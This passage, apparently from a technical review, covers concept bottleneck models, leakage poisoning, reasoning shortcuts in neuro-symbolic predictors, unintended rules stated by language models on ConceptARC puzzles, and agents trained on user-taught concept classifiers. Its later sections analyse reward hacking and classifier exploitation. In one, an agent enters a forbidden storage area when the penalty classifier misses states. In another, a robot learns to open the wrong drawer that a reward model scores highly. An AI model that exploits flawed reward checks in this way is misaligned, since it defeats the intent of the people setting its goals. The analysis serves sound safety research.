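0.4 × storage area + 0.6 × boxes in view,

with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and keeps the robot out of the room if the total exceeds 0.5. This rule makes the right decision for 998 of the 1,000 photographs. In the emptied storeroom, the user corrects "storage area" from no to yes. The total rises from 0 to 0.4, and the robot still goes in. The user has fixed the concept, but f met this combination only once in training and gives too little weight to the concept that matters.

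**Unfamiliar inputs.** In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied interventions on images unlike the training data. They compared plain bottlenecks with newer designs that deliberately let f use more of the image. One of these, the concept embedding model, computes two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, one for "yes" and one for "no". Correcting a concept from "no" to "yes" switches the list, but the new list still depends on the image. With a quarter of the bird concepts available, this design named 74% of species correctly, against 56% for a plain bottleneck.

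The researchers then added speckled noise to the images. With every concept corrected, the plain bottleneck was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because each correction sets a fixed value and f receives nothing else. The concept embedding model was still much less accurate on noisy images, even with the same corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*. The extra information about the image also becomes unfamiliar, and it still affects the answer.

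Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed part c̄ and an image-dependent part r(x), and combines them as

c̄ + (1 − H(p)) · r(x),

where p is the predicted probability that the concept applies and H(p) is its entropy in bits. At p = 0.5 the entropy is 1, so the image-dependent part disappears. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts available, MixCEM's accuracy after interventions was up to about 48% better than the concept embedding model's. Without interventions, noise still did great damage. With 5% of the pixels corrupted, MixCEM named 30% of the birds correctly, compared with 75% on clean images.

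MixCEM relies on the classifier becoming uncertain when the input is unfamiliar. That happened with noise, but it might not happen with a rare combination of familiar things. If the classifier is 99% sure that the answer is no for the emptied storeroom, H(p) is about 0.08, so the model keeps 92% of the image-dependent part.

**A missing concept.** Corrections also cannot supply a concept that nobody listed. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a test in which they controlled every concept. Models had to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types, using features such as foot shape. There were ten kinds of foot, five pointed and five flat, but only six appeared in training. One version of the bottleneck had a general concept for pointed or flat feet, and another had a separate concept for each of the six kinds that an annotator would have seen.

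With the six narrow concepts, the bottleneck correctly classified 92% of robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with new feet, after all the concepts were corrected. All six foot concepts were correctly "no" for the new feet, so f had no information about whether they were pointed. With the general concept, the figures were 93% and 91%. A user runs the same risk by teaching "cellar" and "broom cupboard" when the rule they have in mind covers all storage areas.

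Letting f use more of the image did not solve this. Skirzyński and colleagues tried three designs that do so, and none was more accurate than an ordinary network without concepts, which was right 88% of the time. In the concept embedding model, the embeddings contained the foot shape, but in a form that f could not use. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings of robots with new feet identified the foot shape with 99% accuracy. When the classifier was trained on familiar feet, as f was, its accuracy on the new ones was only 30% to 90%.

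Skirzyński and colleagues also devised a test for leakage. They replaced each concept score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, which kept its judgment about the concept the same. Any drop in accuracy must then come from losing the extra information in the scores. In models whose concept labels came from another AI system, accuracy fell by about as much as it did after real corrections. Replacing all of one such model's concept predictions with the dataset's labels lowered its accuracy from 72% to 54%.

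The benefit of corrections also depends on which mistakes the corrector makes. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

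### Is some leakage harmless?

Many researchers regard leakage as a defect to remove. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the usual training goal is too weak because it requires each concept's representation to predict the concept but not to exclude other information. A representation could contain the entire input and still meet this goal. An intervention that changes the representation may then change much more than the concept. They propose penalizing any part of a representation that can't be predicted from the concept's true value.

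In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise the information that the concept layer keeps about the input. They applied two versions of the penalty to seven bottleneck designs. On bird photographs, both versions improved the accuracy of every design, by 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points, so reducing leakage does not have to lower accuracy. On animal photographs the results were mixed, and several designs became slightly worse.

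Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage by arguing that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the concepts do not determine the answer, a model that uses only them cannot be accurate. The paper calls leakage *benign* if the representations keep all the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers given after every concept has been set to its true value.

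The main experiment used 22 bird concepts. A leaky model, with 500 unlabelled numbers alongside the concepts, identified 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%, and the leaky model did better overall as corrections accumulated. It also used the concepts in much the same way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs that each model's f weighted most heavily. The two lists shared 4.3 entries on average, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. Without the added penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

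These results concern models with either no corrections or corrections added up over many concepts. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) examines what happens when only a few concepts are corrected, which is usually all a busy user will do. A correction can do harm if f has adapted to the model's mistakes. Suppose the robot's classifier gets "storage area" wrong in every dark room, an unlabelled number records that the room is dark, and f has learned to reverse the concept in the dark, so its decisions are right. If the user corrects the concept, f reverses the correct value and makes the wrong decision.

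Verghese and colleagues prove that a correction can increase the expected error by any amount, even if the second of the two conditions for benign leakage holds exactly and the first very nearly does. They also trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders, the error at some point rose above its level before any correction. Adding a penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse reduced this share to 51.4%.

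The harm was small, though. The largest rise in error along an order averaged 0.0054 on the researchers' measure, and the further penalty cut it to 0.0004. The 91.2% includes any rise, however slight. The figures are also averages over many photographs, so error could still have risen a lot on a few unusual ones. Verghese and colleagues think unusual combinations of concepts are part of the cause, because correcting one concept but not those that usually occur with it can give f a combination that was absent from its training data.

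Critics of leakage mostly measure how much extra information the representations contain, while defenders mostly measure accuracy and the response to corrections. How much leakage helps depends largely on what the list of concepts leaves out. In tests by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the concept embedding model beat a plain bottleneck by 6 percentage points with all 112 bird concepts and by 18 points with a quarter of them.

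The defence is incomplete for a user worried about rare states. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may interfere with corrections on unfamiliar inputs and may encourage models to learn spurious correlations, but sets these concerns aside, regarding such correlations as a general problem of neural networks. The experiments on leakage poisoning are more relevant to rare states, and in them the plain bottleneck responded to corrections more reliably.

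### From bird attributes to a concept one user teaches

Most of these experiments use large datasets with many labelled concepts. The bird collection has 11,788 photographs, while the user in the ladder game gave a few hundred labels for one concept. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020, 72 of which used the bird collection.

The labels in the CUB bird dataset are a poor test of rare combinations. Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority label for its species, so if more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow was labeled "black wings". A classifier that correctly said a white-winged crow did not have black wings would therefore be marked wrong. The 112 attributes can also occur in at most 200 combinations in the training data, one for each species. Not all later papers use these simplified labels, but results that depend on them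 cannot show how a classifier treats an atypical bird.

Some evidence about unfamiliar settings is encouraging. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network misidentified the species 63% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. The bottleneck models' concept error rate rose only to about 7%. The researchers' explanation is that many species share each attribute, so the models had seen it against many backgrounds. A user who labels one storage area in one house does not provide that variety.

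Leakage matters less if the agent receives only a yes or no. In the ladder game, the classifier's answer triggers a fixed penalty, so no learned f can exploit the extra detail in a score. Leakage would matter if a designer gave the agent's policy the raw score or an embedding. In either case, the robot whose "storage area" classifier detects boxes will enter the emptied storeroom, because the classifier's answer is wrong there.

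A routine test on 200 held-out photographs would have only an 18% chance of including an emptied storeroom. Skirzyński and colleagues could report accuracy separately for robots with new feet because they could generate as many of these robots as they needed. In a real house, someone would have to think of emptying the storeroom and then photograph it.

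## Correct answers reached through unintended concepts

The bird and x-ray models learned from concept labels. Other systems, called *neuro-symbolic predictors*, have no such labels. A neural network predicts named concepts, and symbolic logic derives the final answer from them using a rule written by a designer. The network has to learn the concepts from examples of correct answers.

### Pedestrians and red lights

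*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a driving example. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and we can assume it otherwise goes. The network learns from camera images labelled only "stop" or "go". Suppose it learns to output "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights. An ambulance then reuses the network with a different rule for emergencies, which allows it to cross a red light but still requires it to stop for pedestrians.

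| On the road | Network's output | Ordinary rule: correct action | Ordinary rule: action taken | Emergency rule: correct action | Emergency rule: action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Go | **Stop** |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Under the ordinary rule, the swap never changes the action, so no amount of ordinary driving data can expose it. In an emergency, the ambulance drives at a pedestrian who is crossing on a green light. The divergence set includes every ordinary scene with just one of the two, so its states are common, but the error matters only in emergencies, which are rare.

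Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*. Let x be an input, y its correct answer and K the rule. The network assigns a probability p(C | x) to each combination of concept values C, and the rule converts these into a probability p(y | x; K) for each answer. Training on n examples maximises

L = (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; K).

A reasoning shortcut is a concept predictor that achieves the highest possible L even though its p(C | x) differs from the distribution of the true concepts. This excludes undertrained networks, whose L could still rise. Further training on the same examples cannot remove a shortcut, because the intended concepts would not score any higher. A shortcut also differs from leakage, because the network is wrong about whether the concept applies.

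### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues also show how to count shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination the network outputs, and β the function that applies the rule. The network fits the training answers if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in training. They assume that the input determines the true concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the network always gives the same output for the same true combination.

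In the driving example, "neither" is the only combination that leads to "go", so the network must label it correctly. The other three combinations all lead to "stop", so the network can label each of them as any of the three. This gives 3³ = 27 possible networks, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. One of the shortcuts outputs "red light" for all three.

Training on emergencies as well removes most of these. "Red light only" is the one combination that requires stopping normally and going in an emergency, so the network must identify it correctly too. The two combinations with a pedestrian require stopping under both rules and remain interchangeable, which leaves 2² = 4 possibilities. All four identify pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether they detect a red light when a pedestrian is present, which doesn't affect the decision under either rule.

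Training on every combination of concepts may not be enough to make a network learn the intended ones if the rule is ambiguous. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program that counts the interpretations of the concepts that fit the answers. Suppose a task has three concepts and the answer is yes when all three apply. With every combination in training, six interpretations fit, one for each way of ordering the concepts. If the answer is instead yes when an odd number apply, 24 fit, because the network can also reverse the meanings of any two concepts. With a single training example, the odd-number rule allows 192 interpretations. The all-three rule allows 48 if the example's answer is yes and 336 if it is no, because a yes means that every concept applies, while a no means only that at least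 one does not.

### How often trained models take shortcuts

Even when a task has many shortcuts, training may avoid them. To measure how often models learn shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor to add two handwritten digits, with only the sums as labels. The training data included every possible pair of digits. The researchers kept 30 models of each kind that predicted the sums almost perfectly, and between 83% and 100% of these had learned a shortcut.

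The shortcuts disappeared when the same network read each digit separately, because the sums then determine the digits. Only 0 + 0 makes 0, which identifies the zeros. Then 0 + 1 identifies the ones, and so on. But when the researchers kept only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones, the shortcuts came back even though the network still read each digit separately. The models' F1 scores were 85% to 99% on the sums but below 1% on the digits. An F1 score combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

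The benchmark suite rsbench, by Bortolotti and colleagues, has tasks of this kind in arithmetic, logic and driving. The researchers used its generator of artificial traffic scenes to test the ambulance case. The figures below are F1 scores in percent.

| System | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (written rules, probabilistic logic) | 80 | 49 | 62 |
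| Logic Tensor Networks (written rules, fuzzy logic) | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck with some concept labels | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model | 90 | 43 | 81 |

Every system did worse under the ambulance rules. The two systems with written rules are the clearest cases because the researchers could change the rules and keep the learned concepts. But the network with the lowest concept score declined the least, so low concept scores do not explain all the differences between designs. The last two networks have no concept layer, so the researchers had to estimate their concepts from internal activity, using a method they describe as noisy.

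Shortcuts also occur with photographs of real roads. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog without concept labels on a dataset with 21 concepts per scene. It scored 71% on the actions and 39% on the concepts.

### When the intended concepts can be identified

So far, the rule has been fixed in advance, except in the last three systems in the table. A concept bottleneck model learns its rule as well as its concepts, so both can be wrong in ways that cancel out. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues analyse this harder case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025). One of their tasks is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it.

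They also prove that training on final answers does recover the intended concepts and rule if all of these conditions hold:

- The input determines the true concepts, so nothing relevant is hidden or undecided.
- The concepts determine the answer.
- The model cannot become more confident in an answer by dividing its probability between two combinations of concepts that lead to different answers.
- No unintended pairing of fixed concept assignments with a fixed rule fits all the training answers.
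- The model fits the training answers as well as possible.

A state that is borderline in meaning breaks the first condition because there is no true concept value to recover. A pedestrian hidden behind a van also breaks it. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet in practice and is also hard to check. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that, even for a fixed rule, deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. No known method can do either quickly in every case.

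The theorem also defines "intended" more loosely than a user would. A model that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" still counts as intended if the learned rule swaps them back. That model always drives correctly under its own rule. But if someone later writes a new rule containing the word "pedestrian" without first checking which learned concept the word refers to, the ambulance's mistake returns.

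The experimental results largely matched the theorem. Adding two digits meets the fourth condition when a single network reads both, and nearly all the methods learned the digits well. When the task was only to say whether the sum was odd, every method scored at least 90% on the answers but below 50% on the digits. Even DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule from the start, scored 99% on the answers and 43% on the digits.

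### What direct labels settle

A user who labels a concept directly provides much stronger evidence than most of these models received. One photograph of a pedestrian at a green light, labelled "pedestrian: yes, red light: no", would contradict the swap. The danger for a classifier trained on a user's own labels is therefore smaller than the shortcut experiments suggest. The experiments are closer to the case of a user who corrects only the agent's actions, because "You should have stopped" gives the final answer without identifying which concept the agent got wrong.

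Labelling only a few concepts may not be enough. In the task with 16 digit pairs, Marconato and colleagues added labels for two of the ten digits. One of the three methods improved from almost zero to 22% on the digits, and the other two remained below 1%. When training also encouraged the network to use all ten digits about equally often, two methods reached 88% and 99%, but the third reached only 42%.

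Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead labelled one image of every digit. Their network maps each image to a point, and the labelled image's point becomes the *anchor* for that digit. For a new image at point z, the probability of a digit with anchor a is proportional to exp(−‖z − a‖²), so digits with closer anchors are more probable. Training on a sum can change how the network classifies an image only by moving the image's point relative to the anchors.

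With these anchors, the same three methods' accuracy on the digits rose from 8–13% to at least 95%. Networks pretrained on the same labelled images and over 150 altered copies, but without anchors, reached only 51–64%. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the method used the labels.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) also uses one labelled image per concept, but avoids designing a new training objective for each task. If the digits in two images sum to 10, nine pairs are possible, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, and a network could fit the label by predicting "8 and 2" every time. The paper's method, Soft-PNet, keeps several of the possible pairs, scores each by how close the two images are to the anchors for that pair's digits, and trains the network towards the pairs that score best.

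An earlier method that searched the possible pairs without anchors read 27% of the digits correctly, compared with 96% for Soft-PNet. On small sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits, the figures were 32% and 99%. The method of Andolfi and Giunchiglia scored 85% and 99% in the same tests, so Soft-PNet did not improve accuracy on the sudoku boards, though it took less time to train. When Soft-PNet kept only one candidate instead of several, its accuracy on the sudoku digits fell to 73%.

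### What the labels leave open

An anchor determines which name belongs to which group of similar images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one label per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every example, but they assume that all images of a concept lie closest to the same anchor. This is nearly true of handwritten digits but may not be true of the rooms of a house. If the anchor for "storage area" is a storeroom full of boxes, an emptied storeroom could lie closer to the anchor for "bedroom". For a state that is rare in the labelled data, the proof therefore assumes that the image lies closest to the right anchor, which is what the user would want to check.

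Models learn concepts less reliably when some have no labelled examples. In a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog scored 94% on the concepts when each had a labelled example, 65% when one had none, 42% when two had none, and 25% without any labels.

Real road scenes are harder still. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 of them with all 21 concepts, and the concept score rose only from 8% to 16%. On the same dataset, Marconato and colleagues used concept labels to raise the concept score from 39% to 61%, while the action score fell from 71% to 68%. The labels did not fix the concepts involved in turning left. In many scenes where a left turn was possible, the annotators had marked as absent the concepts that would justify it, and the model learned that mistake.

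When a model has to learn its rule, even complete and correct concept labels do not determine that rule. For the odd-or-even task, Bortolotti and colleagues left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then reduce each digit to 0 if even and 1 if odd, and subtract the second from the first. This fits the training data because it gives 0 for both kinds of even sum and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. The missing pairs give −1, which never occurred in training. With every digit labelled, a concept bottleneck scored 97% on familiar kinds of pair and 40% on the missing kind. It reached 97% on both only after the researchers also trained its rule directly on true digits paired with answers.

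### Unintended rules in abstract puzzles

Language models can state the rule they are using, so a person can check the rule separately from the answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from the first half of 2025. They used 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection, which test 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the text setting, the models received each grid as a table of numbers, each standing for a colour.

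The researchers classified each stated rule as expressing the intended idea, fitting the examples in some other way, or not fitting them. Pooled over the three models, about 29% of the rules that fitted the examples were unintended. The share was 33% for o3, 32% for Gemini and 20% for Claude.

In one puzzle, the intended concept was the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule instead selected the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Covered shapes tend to have gaps, and this rule would have worked on every test grid for that puzzle. It would fail if the bottom shape were mostly visible and a shape above it were full of holes. Other rules used the arbitrary numbers that the designers had assigned to colours, for example to sort the shapes.

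Unintended rules were much less reliable on new grids. According to the researchers' figures, o3 produced the right grid about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Still, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and about 9% for people, excluding human rules that the researchers could not classify.

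The comparison with people is not quite fair, because people saw pictures and had no colour codes to misuse. When o3 received pictures, it got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so its answers understated its grasp of the concepts. A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer, although the rule and the grid agreed in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. When the models tried the same puzzles three times, their stated rules fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases.

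These models are now old. Reasoning models have since passed human performance on ARC-AGI-1, a better-known benchmark that ConceptARC resembles, but Beger and colleagues did not grade the rules of newer models. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They used only models with public weights, so their results do not cover the strongest commercial systems. The best model solved 63% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of these failures may be mistakes in applying the right rule, and others may come from a rule that matches the intended one on most grids but not all. The researchers could not distinguish the two because they did not grade the models' stated rules.

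In the models' internal representations, puzzles clustered more by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by the concept they were meant to test. Two puzzles about inside and outside could therefore lie far apart if one involved recolouring an object and the other removing one.

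## Agents trained on a concept classifier taught by a user

Unlike the models in these tests, an agent that trains on a concept classifier influences which cases it meets, because training moves it towards states where the classifier's output earns more reward. If the classifier is wrong about a state that the agent would seldom enter by chance, training can lead the agent to enter that state regularly.

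### How PRESCA collects its labels

PRESCA, the system in the ladder game, tries to learn a concept with as few questions as possible. Random states would waste most of the user's answers, since few of them show the agent in the storage area. Soni and colleagues therefore begin with a concept that the agent can already recognise and a causal link that the user supplies. In the simplest setting, the agent can recognise "has the broken ladder", and the user adds that it must be in the storage area to pick that ladder up. PRESCA then works in four steps:

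1. The agent acts at random until it picks up the broken ladder. The state just before must be in the storage area, so PRESCA records it as a yes without asking. It collects 40 of these *seed examples*.
2. The agent takes short random walks from the seeds, and PRESCA asks the user about the states along the way until it has 100 yes answers.
3. PRESCA asks about states drawn from a long period of random exploration until it has 200 no answers.
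4. It trains a small image classifier on the labels, then retrains the agent with a penalty in every state where the classifier outputs yes.

The causal link is not always conclusive. For example, an agent that has just obtained a working ladder may have repaired the broken one or made a new one from planks. In such cases, PRESCA asks the user to check each seed.

The known concept can also be several links away from the storage area, as "has a ladder" and "ladder at the target" are. PRESCA then has to learn the concepts in between. To save labels, it asks the user to draw a box around the part of an image that shows the concept, then searches unlabelled images for similar patches. It labels the 5% of images that best match each box as yes, and the 75% that match least well overall as no. Some of these automatic labels will be wrong, but the intermediate classifiers only have to be good enough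 to find seeds. If too many seeds fail the user's check, PRESCA goes back to asking for ordinary labels. It never uses the patches to train the final "storage area" classifier.

| Concept known at the start | Label queries | Patches marked | Label queries if PRESCA uses no patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the broken ladder | 303 | None needed | 303 |
| Has a ladder | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder at the target | 382 | 30 | 689 |

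In every setting, the agent delivered the ladder on all ten test maps and never entered the storage area. An agent trained on the original rewards also delivered the ladder every time, but it always went through the storage area.

### Why the test could not reveal rare disagreements

The user in this experiment was a program that always answered correctly. Its labels had none of the noise that a person would add by hesitating over borderline states or changing their mind.

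The labels and the evaluation also came from the same ten maps. A hundred yes answers is an average of ten per map. If a storage area covers two cells and the agent can face four ways, there are eight combinations of cell and direction, and ten random draws would include about six of them. A classifier could therefore do well on these maps largely by memorizing them. The agent certainly depended on them, because tabular Q-learning stores a separate value for each action in each state and so has no learned values for an unfamiliar map. Soni and colleagues could have tested the classifier on new maps by retraining the agent there. Even that might not have been enough, because if the classifier missed the whole storage area on one new map in ten, a test on ten new maps would have a 35% chance of including no such map.

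PRESCA's two assumptions about concepts suggest where it would make mistakes. *Locality* means if a concept applies in one state, it probably applies in states a few actions away. *Rarity* means a concept applies in only a small share of states.

Short walks are justified when a concept is local, but they also keep the yes examples close together. Every walk starts beside a broken ladder, which makes the classifier more likely to confuse "on the green patch" with "close to a broken ladder". A far corner of a large storage area would be underrepresented, and a second storage area with no ladder would produce no seeds. In these places the classifier would probably give a false no, which leaves the agent free to enter. Some concepts are not local. "Facing the target", for example, can stop applying after a single turn, so many walk queries would return a no.

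Because storage states are rare, "no" examples are easy to find, but few of them lie near the boundary of the storage area. Rarity also means that "yes" examples make up a much larger share of the labels than storage states do of the agent's surroundings. Suppose that two of the 49 cells are storage, that the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, and that the labelled examples of each class are representative of that class. A classifier trained on one "yes" for every two "no" examples might give a state a 50% probability of being storage when the correct figure in the agent's actual surroundings is about 8%. The classifier should therefore tend to give false "yes" answers in states that resemble both kinds of example, while still giving false "no" answers in parts of the storage area that the walks never reached.

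### When the forbidden route pays

Full compliance required less of the classifier than it may seem. The two-point bonus for the broken ladder only equals the penalty for one state that the classifier flags as storage. Delivering the ladder earns 1 point, and each step costs 0.0045. Let k be the number of flagged states on the forbidden route, and suppose that the permitted route has none. If we ignore discounting, the practice of giving later rewards less weight, the forbidden route's advantage is

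2 − 2k − 0.0045 × (its extra steps).

| Flagged states on the forbidden route | Forbidden route, before step costs | Permitted route, before step costs | Better choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Forbidden route |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Whichever is shorter |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | Permitted route |

If the classifier misses every storage state on the route, the agent gets more reward by going in unless that takes more than 444 extra steps, far too many for a seven-by-seven grid. If it flags one state, the bonus and the penalty cancel out, and the agent goes in if that saves any steps. If it flags two or more, the agent stays out.

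Suppose fetching the ladder takes the agent through four storage states, as it arrives, picks up the ladder and turns twice to face the exit. A classifier that missed two of them would still produce perfect compliance. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a very good classifier from one that misses half of these states.

Whether such misses do harm depends on how they are grouped. If the classifier misses each storage state 10% of the time, independently of the others, it will miss all four once in 10,000 times. But if a classifier with the same error rate fails to recognise one storage area in ten, it misses all four states together, and the forbidden route is worthwhile for the agent on one map in ten. An agent also compares many routes during training, so it needs only one that the classifier fails to flag.

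False alarms can cancel the effect of a correct penalty. If the permitted route contains one wrongly flagged corridor, the agent loses 2 points there too, so a single flagged state on the forbidden route no longer deters the agent from taking it. If the corridor is the only way to the target, delivering a ladder made from planks earns 1 − 2 = −1. The agent may lose less by standing still, since it loses one point only after 222 idle steps.

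Soni and colleagues intend the penalty to be large enough that the best policy always avoids the concept. A penalty of 20 points would make one flagged state decisive, but it would not affect a route with no flagged states, and each false alarm would subtract ten times as many points.

### Treating the classifier's output as evidence

PRESCA applies its penalty as if the classifier were always right. An earlier system by some of the same researchers, described in *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), relied on its classifiers more cautiously, even though they were very accurate. The system explains why an agent rejected a plan the user suggested. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a user may ask why the character jumped over a skull instead of walking left. The system answers that moving left is only possible when there is no skull on the left.

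To find such a requirement, the program samples nearby states in which the action works. A concept that is absent from any of these states can't be a requirement, so the simplest method removes it from the candidates. A separate classifier for each concept checks whether that concept is present in a state. These classifiers averaged 99.72% accuracy in Montezuma's Revenge, and 99.46% and 99.34% in two versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

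That accuracy was still too low for the simple method, because one false "absent" label permanently eliminates a correct answer. If the Montezuma classifiers missed a concept as often as they made errors overall, there would be a 75% chance of at least one miss in 500 sampled states. Sreedharan and colleagues found that with some of the less accurate classifiers, the method eliminated the true requirement and left no candidates.

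The program treats each classifier output as a noisy observation. It keeps a probability for every candidate, updates it using the classifier's measured error rates, and drops the candidate only when the probability falls below 1%. Suppose a candidate starts at 50%, the concept is present in a fifth of all states, and the classifier is wrong 0.28% of the time. After three observations of "present", the probability is about 99%. A false "absent" then lowers it to 30%, so the program keeps the candidate. If the false "absent" had come first, it would have lowered the probability to 0.4%, and the program would have dropped the candidate. In the experiments, the method found the correct explanation every time.

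Averaging over many observations works here because the program samples states without regard to where its classifiers fail. An agent that trains on a classifier's output samples differently, because it most often visits the states that give the highest reward.

### Agents that seek a concept

The best-studied cases involve robots rewarded when a classifier recognises success. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh, Yang and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and place a book on a shelf. For each task, a user supplied 80 images of a successful result. The classifier estimated the probability p(s) that each new camera image s showed success, and the robot's reward was log p(s).

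The danger is *classifier exploitation*, in which an agent gains reward by reaching states where the classifier is wrong. The robot can move objects into arrangements unlike any in the training images, and the classifier may rate some of these as successes. Supplying examples of failure in advance prevents this only if they cover every kind of state the robot could reach.

Singh and colleagues had the robot ask for help during training instead. At fixed intervals, it showed the user the state with the highest p(s) it had reached since the last question and asked whether that state was a success. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain worked less well. The classifier only had to be free of false positives that the robot could exploit, not accurate everywhere. Because the robot tries to reach states the classifier rates highly, the false positives it exploits should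 be among those states. Each training run used 25 to 75 questions over 6,200 to 25,000 robot steps.

The researchers combined these questions with VICE, a method that trains the classifier to treat every state the robot visits as a failure. Some of those states are successes, but the user's success images counteract the wrong labels. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Questions and VICE | Questions only | VICE only | Classifier fixed in advance |
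|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth over box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book onto shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The classifier fixed in advance never produced a successful policy. Asking the user questions without VICE also failed completely on the bookshelf task. Ten trials are too few to establish that combining questions with VICE is close to perfect, but the contrast with the fixed classifier is large and appears in all three tasks.

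More recent robots use general reward models, which score camera images against a written instruction and need no new labels for each task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used one such model, Robometer, to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The robot got better at the task but also learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, while the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. With the simulator's own record of success as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

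Two routine checks would not have revealed the problem. Success was rising, and the reward model appeared to distinguish success from failure, with an AUC of 0.85. That overall figure was high because only about 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer. In the other failures the robot mostly achieved little, and the AUC for success against these was above 0.9. For success against opening the wrong drawer, it was 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

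Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards the policy but also holds it close to its starting point. If an outcome c had frequency p₀(c) before training, its frequency afterwards is

p(c) = p₀(c) · E[e^(r/β) | c] / E[e^(r/β)],

where r is the reward, E is an average over the original policy's attempts, and β sets how tightly training holds the policy in place. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes were far above the overall average, so both became more common. The wrong drawer did not have to score higher than the right one.

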